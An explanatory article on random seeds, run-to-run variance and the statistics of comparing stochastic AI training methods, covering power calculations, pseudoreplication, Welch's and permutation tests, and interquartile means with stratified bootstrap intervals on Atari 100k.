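# Repeated runs and valid statistical inference in experiments with stochastic AI systems

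## Random seeds, runs and the variation between them

Most AI experiments involve chance. A neural network starts training from random numbers, sees its training examples in random order, and often picks its outputs at random from a range of likely ones. Repeating an experiment with new random numbers gives a somewhat different result. In experiments from 2026, the gap between repeats of the same training ranged from under half a percentage point to more than forty.

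Variation between runs makes methods hard to compare. If method A scores 76 and method B scores 74, the difference may come from the methods or from chance, and one run of each is not enough to tell which. Statistical inference uses a limited number of runs to work out which explanation the results support, and how strongly. Because repeated runs cost money, researchers disagree about how many to do. They also disagree about whether to spend the budget on more training runs, more tests of one trained model, or a larger test.

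### Configurations, runs and seeds

A *configuration* is one fixed choice of method, settings, model and data. A *run* is one complete execution of a configuration, and it gives one result. A run that produces a new trained model is a *training run*. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained an existing language model further on Greek text and tested it on 1,000 questions. The model, the text and the training settings made up the configuration. Training and testing the model once was a run, which gave a score of 76.2. Each test question is an *item*, and each try by one fixed model at one item is an *attempt*. A model that samples its words at random may get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

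Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed arithmetic rule that the computer applies over and over to its own last answer. Here is a toy version: multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, the rule gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Starting from 2, it gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. The starting number is the *random seed*, and it fixes the whole sequence. (The second sequence runs into the first after three steps, because this rule has only sixteen possible states. Serious generators have so many that such collisions practically never happen.)

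A second run with the same seed therefore adds no new evidence. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world, then repeated six of the training runs with their original seeds. Each repeat ended with the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the original run, bit for bit. This was a useful check on the software, though parallel hardware can introduce small differences even with a fixed seed. A *replicate* is a run of the same configuration with fresh, independent randomness, which in practice means a new seed.

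### What a seed controls

One seed can reach a surprising number of places. In the toolkit that the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) documents, a single number controls how the software splits the data, which false answers it plants in the training text, how it shuffles that text, which parts of the network it switches off at each training step, and even the resampling in the final statistics. Across the field, the main things a seed may control are these:

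- The initial weights. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step from a random starting point, and different starting points lead to different trained networks. Where researchers train an existing model further, the seed may set only the starting values of a small added part, as it did for Kirouane and Petrocheilos.
- The order of the data, and sometimes the choice of data. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, trained a model to click on the right part of a screen. Their seed selected which 8,000 training prompts the model saw as well as the order in which it saw them.
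- Noise during training. Some methods inject fresh random numbers at every step. The image generators that Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, studied learn by removing random noise from pictures, and the seed fixes that noise. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and error, the seed also fixes which actions the model tries.
- The simulated environment. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world an integer fixes where the walls, the agent and the objects stand.
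- The sampled outputs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws one. The developers of the Arabic language models in *Jais 3* (2026) tested each model three times on every benchmark and varied only this seed.
- Stochastic inputs, meaning test material that a program generates at random. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, draws its questions this way. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, the seed picks the topic and the false fact that goes into the notes.

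What a seed controls depends on the code, and researchers sometimes find out late. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights but not the data shuffling, so the runs for all three seeds used the same examples in the same order. The reported standard deviations therefore leave out the ordinary variation from data order, as the paper's appendix notes. The choice of seeds can also matter. *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026) describes a common arrangement for training on several processors at once, in which processor *r* starts its random number generators from the base seed plus *r*. With eight processors, base seeds 0 and 1 would share seven starting numbers. The paper's experiments used base seeds 0, 42 and 1027, which are far enough apart to avoid any overlap with up to 42 processors.

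### Why one run is one observation

Each run makes one set of random draws and produces one number. Even if that number is based on thousands of questions and weeks of computing, it is only one sample from the range of results the configuration could have produced.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks comparing data sets and training recipes, with one run each, and built five new data sets to fix the problems the comparisons seemed to show. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect they had been interpreting, and they discarded five conclusions they had already written down.

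Testing one trained model more thoroughly does not show how much scores vary between training runs. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained a model three times by the same method and got scores of 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When they instead drew fresh answers from one trained model, the score on their large tests typically moved by about 0.6 points. Dufour and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on a larger scale. They trained 25 image generators from the same recipe, produced ten sets of images from each, and scored every set on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better. The average score was 34.7. The typical spread was 0.14 between sets from the same generator and 0.44 between generators, about three times as much.

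The variation between training runs is not always large. Li Chen and colleagues ran the last training stage with three seeds, and the scores stayed within 0.9 points of each other on all three tests they checked. But each run continued from the same half-trained model, so the seed could affect only the last stage. I would not take their result as evidence that the variation is small between full training runs.

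With only one run per configuration, an experimenter cannot directly measure how much results vary between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of design choices in small language models, at first with one run per combination. Its statistical model then had as many unknowns as observations, which left no data for estimating the noise. A standard workaround assumes that most true effects are zero and infers the noise from the measured effects. It gave an uncertainty of 0.0102 on the scale of the models' prediction error. Repeated runs later gave about 0.0013 for an effect averaged over two seeds. Doubling the number of runs explains only a factor of about 1.4 in this gap, which suggests that the workaround had mistaken real effects for noise.

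### Spread, precision and tests

The *standard deviation* measures the spread of results between single runs. To compute it, take each result's distance from the average, square the distances, add them up, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. For 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, the average is 73.8 and the standard deviation is 4.4 points.

The *standard error* is the spread the average would show if someone repeated the whole three-run experiment many times. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4.4/√3, or 2.5 points. People often confuse it with the standard deviation. Extra runs reduce the standard error, but they don't change how much the configuration varies from run to run, so they make the estimate of the standard deviation more precise without making it smaller.

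A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true average in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. It is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is about 2 with many runs but 4.3 with three, because three results give only a rough estimate of the spread. With three runs, the interval for the Greek model is about 63 to 85. With 25 generators, Dufour and colleagues could estimate their average score of 34.7 to within 0.18.

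*Significance* concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Reveron-Fonseca trained two versions of a simple network on the same ten seeds and gave one version the current time step as an extra input. This is a *paired comparison* because the two versions share their seeds and the analysis uses the ten differences between them. The version with the time step did better on every seed. If the extra input made no difference, each of the ten differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, give an average as extreme as the observed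 one, so p is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With three seeds there are only eight patterns, so this test cannot give a p-value below 2/8 = 0.25, however large the differences are.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. In the same study, a network with memory beat a memoryless network with a clock by 3.3 points, a difference significant at the 0.05 level. Reveron-Fonseca had decided beforehand to count only a gap of at least 15 points as an advantage of memory, and so recorded the hypothesis as unsupported.

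*Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a stated size. It allows a researcher to work out the number of runs in advance. For a comparison of two recipes at the usual 0.05 threshold and 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the standard approximation:

runs per recipe ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 1.28 from the power. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, confirming their largest effect of 6.3 points would take 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points would take 40, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Neither was feasible for them. The 4.4 was estimated from only three runs, so a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points is plausible. With those limits in the formula, the 11 runs become anywhere between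 3 and about 400. The top of that range is hard to believe, but the calculation shows that three runs give only a very rough estimate of how many runs are needed.

### Observations that are not independent

All of this assumes that the observations are independent. The most common mistake in counting them is *pseudoreplication*, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a computer network once, records the delay of a million data packets, and reports a tiny standard error for a sample of one million. All the packets passed through the same simulated network under the same seed, so the student has a million measurements of one experimental unit.

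How serious the mistake is depends on the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between groups rather than within them. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Suppose a model makes several attempts at each question, and the attempts at one question form a group. If the variance in difficulty between questions is 0.15 and the variance between attempts at the same question is 0.10, the intraclass correlation is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10) = 0.6. Repeats add nothing when the correlation is 1, because every attempt at a question gives the same outcome, and they are as good as attempts at different questions when it is 0.

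Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation between repeated attempts at the same problem for 16 language models, each of which tried 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of the problems, a model's five attempts either all passed or all failed. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ for groups of *m* observations with correlation ρ. For five attempts and a correlation of 0.74, this factor is about 4, so a model's 495 attempts under one prompt are roughly as informative as 124 independent ones about how it would do on new problems. A confidence interval that ignores the grouping is about half as wide as it should be.

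Runs that share a seed can form a group as well. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, five models shared each seed, and therefore the same topic and the same false fact. Their results correlated at 0.69, so the 45 runs gave about as much information as 12 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to reduce each independent unit to one number before doing any statistics. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) does this with the seed as the unit, however many interventions the researchers performed on the resulting network.

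A high intraclass correlation can also be a good sign, depending on what the groups are. *DERELAB* reports 0.949 for groups that each hold one model's scores, under one test condition, on 20 fresh sets of questions. This means that a model's score hardly depends on which set it got. The correlation also depends on how different the eight tested models were, so a high value does not guarantee that the benchmark can separate two models of nearly equal strength.

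### The variance of an average score

A typical experiment has several of these layers at once. Say a researcher trains R models from one configuration, gives all of them the same I items, and lets each model make K attempts at each item. The overall average then has the variance

run variance / R + item variance / I + run-by-item variance / (R × I) + attempt variance / (R × I × K)

and its square root is the standard error. Each source of variation shrinks with the number of independent draws that the design makes from it. The rule comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists have long used for test scores and ratings, and Reveron-Fonseca uses the same formula for his agents, with maps in the role of items.

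Run variance reflects how much independently trained models differ in overall ability. Item variance reflects how much items differ in difficulty for all the models alike. Run-by-item variance reflects how much the models differ on particular items, beyond their differences in overall ability. Attempt variance reflects how much results vary when the same model attempts the same item repeatedly.

An experiment might use three training runs and 500 items, with one attempt at each item per run. Suppose the run variance is 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2 points between trained models), the item variance is 0.15, the attempt variance is 0.10 and there is no run-by-item variance. Items are scored 1 or 0, so these item and attempt variances suit a model that gets about half the items right. The variance of the mean score is 0.0004/3 + 0.15/500 + 0.10/1,500 = 0.000133 + 0.0003 + 0.000067 = 0.0005,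 which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. The table repeats the calculation for some larger experiments, with the variance terms in units of 0.0001.

| Runs | Items | Attempts per item | Run term | Item term | Attempt term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 500 | 10 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.9 points |
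| 3 | 2,000 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.5 points |

Making ten attempts per item instead of one takes ten times as much testing but lowers the standard error by only a tenth of a point. The number of attempts per item, K, appears only in the last term, which was the smallest even with one attempt. With unlimited attempts, the standard error would still be 2.1 points.

The item term belongs in the sum only if the claim extends beyond this fixed test to other items like these. Reveron-Fonseca's measurements show how much this can matter. For his memoryless network, the run variance was 0.0032, the map variance 0.0911, the run-by-map variance 0.0184 and the attempt variance 0.1313. With 30 training runs, 64 maps and three re-evaluations, the formula gives a standard error of about 4.0 points for maps in general and 1.2 points for those 64 maps. Adding more training runs would barely reduce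 the first figure.

Attempt noise matters on small tests because it is averaged over fewer items. In *Jais 3*, almost 90% of scores varied by less than a point between repeated tests of the same model, but the noisiest benchmark, which had only 100 questions, had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The formula gives 3.2 points for one trained model, 100 items and the attempt variance of 0.10 from the example above. Attempt noise can also dominate when a result depends on a threshold. Reveron-Fonseca used each agent's learning curve to judge whether it had "acquired" the task, and 76% of the variation in that yes-or-no verdict came from the randomness of the test episodes. Three re-evaluations per agent cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46, but only from 11 to 9 for plain success rates at the end of training.

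The formula extends to any other source of variation a researcher wants to average over. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to language models that grade students' writing, where the wording of the instructions and the choice of grading model add terms to the formula. On simulated data, one call to one model with one prompt gave a reliability of 0.74 out of a maximum of 1. Five repeats of that call raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88.

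*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating the variances with a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in actual use. A pilot gives a rough estimate at best. Using three grading models, Kishore estimated the variance between models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

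## Repeat the whole training run and test the difference

Anyone who uses a published training method will train a new model with new random numbers, and will get one result from the range the method can produce. On one view of how to spend a limited budget, this makes the training run the unit of evidence. To compare two methods, a researcher should train several models with each and test whether the gap between the two groups is larger than chance would explain. The researcher should use a power calculation to fix the number of models beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs until the difference looks significant will eventually get a significant result, even between identical methods.

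Extra questions and attempts do not reduce the variance between training runs, so the case for repeating the whole run is strongest where that variance is large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the usual margin of error for a 1,000-question benchmark at 3.4 points either way, which covers only chance in the choice of questions. They judged the variation between their training runs to be roughly twice as large.

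### Ten runs of one algorithm

Results in reinforcement learning strengthened this argument. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns points for running, and changed only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. A t-test on the two averaged curves gave p = 0.0016, although both groups used the same algorithm and settings. An earlier workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), had found similar gaps for TRPO and another algorithm, DDPG. It also noted that several known codebases included routines that search for the best random seed.

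The demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the split that puts the five best runs together will nearly always show a large gap. One split shows that a large gap can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The reported p-value is also an average over the whole learning curve, not the result of a test on ten final scores.

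Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. Their opening example uses the same DDPG code for two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, presents them as different algorithms, and gets p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a significant difference. At a threshold of 0.05, a sound test should find one 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test found one slightly more often. The bootstrap test, which resamples each group's results with replacement and checks whether the resulting range of differences excludes zero, found one about 10% of the time.

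A suitable test keeps the false positive rate near the chosen significance level even with five runs. The larger problem with few runs is missing real differences. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues on a simulated walking task, the ACKTR algorithm's average score was 44% higher than DDPG's, but a t-test on five runs of each gave p = 0.33.

### Welch's t-test

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference. The original version assumes that both methods vary equally from run to run, which is often false. Welch's version lets each method have its own standard deviation *s*:

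t = (average A − average B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here *n* is the number of runs of each method. The larger *t* is, the harder the difference is to put down to chance. How large it has to be depends on the degrees of freedom, a number that expresses how much information the runs give about the spread:

degrees of freedom = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)]

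With many degrees of freedom, *t* must exceed 1.96 for significance at the 0.05 level. This threshold is higher when there are few degrees of freedom, as is the multiple used for a confidence interval.

Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, one that adds noise to the robot's actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five runs of the first averaged 3,523 (standard deviation 1,341), and five runs of the second averaged 4,905 (standard deviation 990). The difference of 1,382 has a standard error of 745, so t = 1.85. With 7.4 degrees of freedom, t would have to exceed 2.34 for significance at the 5% level, and p is 0.10. They calculated that five runs of each variant had a 51% chance of missing a real difference of this size and that ten runs would cut the chance to 19%. (This is for a one-sided test. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs to get the same chance.)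 With ten runs of each variant, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant. The paper gives p = 0.0037, though the averages and standard deviations it reports give about 0.011.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) compared six tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using thousands of small samples drawn from artificial distributions and from 192 real runs each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3. Welch's test was the most reliable. Its false-positive rate rose to about 10% when one method's results were strongly skewed, and they recommend a significance threshold of 0.01 in doubtful cases. Rank-based tests, the textbook choice when data are not normally distributed, performed badly when the two methods' distributions had different shapes, and more runs made them worse. The bootstrap test gave too many false positives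 with fewer than about 50 runs.

The table shows how often Welch's test found a real difference at a threshold of 0.05 in their simulations with normally distributed results. The differences are in units of the standard deviation between runs.

| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
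| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

With three runs, the test's chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation is about equal to its false positive rate.

### Deriving the number of runs

Conversely, the power formula from the previous section gives the number of runs needed to detect a chosen difference. To derive it, suppose two methods have the same standard deviation σ and a researcher runs each one *n* times. Each average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n). The observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

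Now let the true difference be *d*. Observed differences scatter around *d* with the same standard error, and 90% of them lie above *d* minus 1.28 standard errors. For 90% power, that point has to coincide with the significance line:

d − 1.28 × σ√(2/n) = 1.96 × σ√(2/n)

Solving for *n* gives

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / d)²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes 16 runs per method, compared with 21 at 90% power. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between language model training runs. With that much variation, 80% power requires 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

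Only the standard deviation between independent runs belongs in this formula. Scores also vary between checkpoints (saved versions of a model during one training run) and with the choice of test questions, but Verma warns that neither kind of variation can support a claim about how many seeds a comparison needs.

Testing several differences requires more runs. With five comparisons at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 25%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.01 and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that their largest effect required 11 runs per recipe, and the stricter threshold raises that to 15.

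### Why the formula is too optimistic

The formula treats σ as known. In practice the researcher estimates it twice, once to plan the experiment and once to analyse it, and each estimate increases the number of runs needed.

The second estimate raises the critical value above 1.96, as in Welch's test, but for the Greek study this only increases the number of runs needed from 11 to 12. The higher critical value matters more when the calculated number of runs is very small. For a difference of two standard deviations at 80% power, the formula gives 4 runs, but in the simulations above even 5 runs reached only 77% power.

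The first estimate of the standard deviation can be badly wrong. For three runs from a normal distribution, the squared estimate divided by the true variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that this ratio falls below *x* is 1 − e^(−x). The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so the ratio of planned to needed runs follows the same distribution. A three-run pilot therefore gives too few runs 63% of the time, and less than half the number needed 39% of the time. Colas and colleagues worked through a similar case with a five-run pilot. If the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, which is unlucky but not rare, the calculation gives 7 runs where 17 are needed.

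The same kind of calculation gives the Greek study's interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points around its estimate of 4.4. With three runs, twice the squared estimate (here 38.7) divided by the true variance falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases, so the limits are √(38.7/7.38) = 2.3 and √(38.7/0.0506) = 27.7.

A cautious planner would use an upper confidence bound on the true standard deviation. At 80% confidence, that bound is 9.3 points, which raises the number of runs needed from 11 to 46. If the estimate of 4.4 had come from 20 pilot runs, the same precaution would require only 15 runs. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is statistically sound but awkward in practice because the pilot would then be larger than many of the experiments it is meant to plan.

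The 6.3-point effect in the Greek calculation is probably an overestimate, because it was the largest of many noisy estimates. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision. The three scores, 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, also don't look like draws from a normal distribution. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that roughly one run in three fails and scores about 8 points low. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. If training does sometimes fail this way, the average and standard deviation describe a typical run poorly, and the failure rate might be more useful.

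### The permutation test

A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If two methods are the same, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, so every way of dividing the runs into two groups is equally likely. The p-value is the share of these groupings whose difference is at least as large as the observed one.

With three runs of each method, a permutation test has 20 ways to split the six results into two groups of three. The most extreme split puts all the A runs above all the B runs, and its reverse is equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The test can therefore never reach the 0.05 level, even if one method scores 90 every time and the other 10. With four runs per method there are 70 splits and the smallest p-value is 2/70 = 0.029, and with five it is 2/252 = 0.008. Welch's test can give much smaller p-values with three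 runs, but only because it assumes that the results are roughly normal, which three runs cannot confirm.

In the comparison of tests by Colas and colleagues, the permutation test gave significant results with two and three runs per method. Because of this limit, an exact test cannot do that at the 0.05 level. Most likely, their program counted only groupings with a strictly larger difference than the observed one and left out the observed grouping itself. Their advice never to use a permutation test with fewer than 10 runs per method may therefore result from a fault in the program. When the methods are identical, the exact test's false-positive rate cannot exceed the threshold.

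Kirouane and Petrocheilos used an exact permutation test for the only accuracy effect they kept. Over the project, they had trained six models on reasoning examples alone and nine in two phases, with ordinary conversational examples in the second phase. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7. The p-value was 0.0008, or 4 of the 5,005 ways to divide the fifteen runs into groups of six and nine. A single pair of runs had shown a similar gap of 6.3 points, but they rightly refused to rely on it.

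The fifteen runs were left over from earlier work on the project, and both groups mixed versions of the training text. When the test reshuffled labels only among runs on the same version, 16 arrangements were possible. The observed arrangement gave the second most extreme result, for a p-value of 0.125. The smallest possible p-value was 0.0625, so this stricter test had almost no chance of settling the question. I think the effect is probably real, but a planned experiment with the same texts in both groups would be much better evidence.

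A single-run comparison can't establish that two methods are equal, either. The same study trained one model on 15,607 examples chosen for their well-structured reasoning and another on the same number chosen at random. They scored 69.5 and 69.0, and the paper concludes that data selection does nothing. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Confirming the predicted 2-point advantage would take about 100 runs of each method.

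### How often a significant result repeats

If an experiment gives a p-value just under 0.05 and the true difference equals the observed one, a repeat of the experiment will give a significant result only about half the time.

*Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) tested this reasoning in four simulation studies, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In one study, Berrar compared two identical classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) and gave one the correct answers to a small share of the test cases, which created a real advantage of adjustable size. With 3% of the answers, the average test statistic corresponded to p = 0.034, yet only 496 of the 1,000 experiments were significant. With 7%, it corresponded to p = 0.004, and about 97% were significant. Across the four studies, a result had about a 95% chance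 of repeating when its p-value was near 0.003.

These studies compared classifiers across data sets or across splits of one data set, not across repeated training runs. The 50% figure also applies to repeated runs because it follows from the reasoning above, but the 0.003 threshold depends on the test and the number of observations. For Welch's test with ten runs per method, a similar calculation gives a threshold of about 0.001. All these figures assume that the first experiment measured the difference accurately. When power is low, significant results tend to overestimate it. In the Greek study, with three runs per recipe and an estimated standard deviation of 4.4, an observed difference would have to reach about 10 points to be significant. A true 6.3-point effect would reach significance only if chance inflated the observed difference to that level.

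### The cost

The main objection is that nobody can afford this. Comparing two recipes takes 22 training runs at 11 per recipe, or 80 at the 40 per recipe needed to detect a 3.2-point effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither, although they were only adapting existing models on a single eight-GPU machine. A laboratory that trains a very large model from scratch may be able to afford only one full run.

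Large effects need few runs. If the largest effect in the Greek study had been 12.6 points, twice its actual size, four runs per recipe would have given 90% power. Some effects are far larger than that. The original model wrote a median of 1,010 words of reasoning per question, and the three retrained models wrote 132, 148 and 152, so it is clear without a power calculation that retraining shortened the reasoning. Reasoning length varied little across the three seeds, while accuracy varied enough to make comparisons hard. A researcher with few runs can therefore often do better by choosing an outcome that varies less.

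Verma suggests reducing the variation between runs. In one experiment, a model with weights compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much as the 16-bit version, which cut the number of seeds needed to support the same claim from 56 to about 7. But a 4-bit model is a different configuration, so this is little help in learning how the 16-bit version behaves. Paired comparisons can also reduce the noise.

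The reply is weaker for the small gains that many papers report. A 2-point improvement may be useful, and several together may matter a great deal, but confirming each one takes dozens of runs when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 points. With three runs per recipe and the Greek study's standard deviation, the true difference would have to be about 16 points to have a 90% chance of reaching significance.

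## Run a few times and report intervals and robust averages

Verma calculates that confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99 training runs per method. Reinforcement-learning researchers commonly do three to ten, and even five runs on each of some 50 Atari video games, a standard test suite, take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) accepts that most researchers lack the compute for more runs. It recommends dropping the yes-or-no significance test, pooling the runs over a whole suite of tasks, and reporting an interval around an average that a few extreme scores cannot dominate.

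Critics of significance tests object that people misread them. Readers take a non-significant result as proof that two methods are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. An interval shows how large the difference might plausibly be, but it does not make the evidence stronger. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a test at the 0.05 level finds a difference exactly when the matching 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. Researchers can report both a test and an interval. For each of his main comparisons, Reveron-Fonseca gave an exact permutation test and a bootstrap interval, with a t-interval as a check.

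Pooling results across games reduces the number of runs needed per game. If 26 games are about equally noisy, an average over all of them with five runs each uses 130 training runs, and its standard error is about a fifth of the standard error for one game (1/√26). However, the researcher can then draw conclusions only about the suite as a whole, not about individual games.

### The tools on a small example

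Games have different scoring scales, so researchers first rescale the results, usually setting random play to 0 and an average human's score to 1. Here are invented results for two methods, each with three training runs on four games.

| Game | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Tennis | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Racing | 0.6, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
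| Pinball | 1.0, 4.0, 7.0 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |

Method A has the higher mean, 1.38 against 0.80, but only because of two Pinball runs. Many papers avoided this problem by using the median of the per-game averages (0.65 for A and 0.75 for B). The median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so A's median would stay the same even if A scored zero in every Maze run.

The *interquartile mean* pools all twelve scores, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. For A, that removes 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3 at the bottom and 1.1, 4.0 and 7.0 at the top. The remaining six average 0.67. B's interquartile mean is 0.75, so the ranking reverses.

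The *stratified bootstrap* estimates how much the 0.67 might change with a new set of runs. There are no new runs, so it imitates them by drawing from the old ones:

1. For each game separately, draw three scores at random from A's three, putting each one back before the next draw. Maze might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, Tennis 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, Racing 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, and Pinball 1.0, 1.0, 7.0. "Stratified" means that the draws stay within each game, so every game keeps its weight.
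2. Compute the interquartile mean of the twelve drawn scores, here 0.68.
3. Repeat many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repeats.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

To compare two methods, the researcher resamples both and records the difference each time. Comparing two separate intervals by eye is less reliable, because they can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

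A *performance profile* plots, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it. Eight of B's twelve runs score above 0.5, compared with seven of A's, but two of A's runs score above 2.0 and none of B's do. The curves cross, so which method is better depends on the threshold. An outlier has little effect on the curve, because one run can move it by at most 1/12 at any point.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A on the same game, averaged over the games. The estimate comes from comparing every run of B with every run of A on each game, counting a tie as half a win and ignoring how large each win is. B wins 5.5 of the 9 pairs on Maze, 6 on Tennis, 6 on Racing and 3 on Pinball, for a total of 20.5 of 36, or 57%.

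### Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues tried these tools on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an algorithm's practice on each game to 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. They trained five well-known algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) and a variant of DrQ 100 times on every game, then trained DER another 100 times for a more exact reference. The 18,200 training runs took 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days. By repeatedly drawing a few runs from these collections, they could see what a small study would have reported.

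Many published medians were far from what a typical repeat of the same study would give. The published results ranked OTR above DER, but DER is probably better. The sample median is also biased when there are few runs. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over the DrQ variant. The interquartile mean was much less sensitive to the number of runs. Between three and 100 runs, its expected value for SPR changed by 0.006, while the median's changed by 0.05.

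They also tested how small an improvement each measure could detect. They took two sets of SPR runs and raised the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean needed far fewer. When they left the scores unchanged, medians based on 100 runs could still differ by 20%, even though both sets came from the same algorithm.

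Some of the discrepancies came from differences in how runs were scored, not from too few runs, and intervals don't correct for such differences. CURL's published results used the best of ten evaluations made during each training run. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, the older baseline, the same way, it far outperformed CURL's published score.

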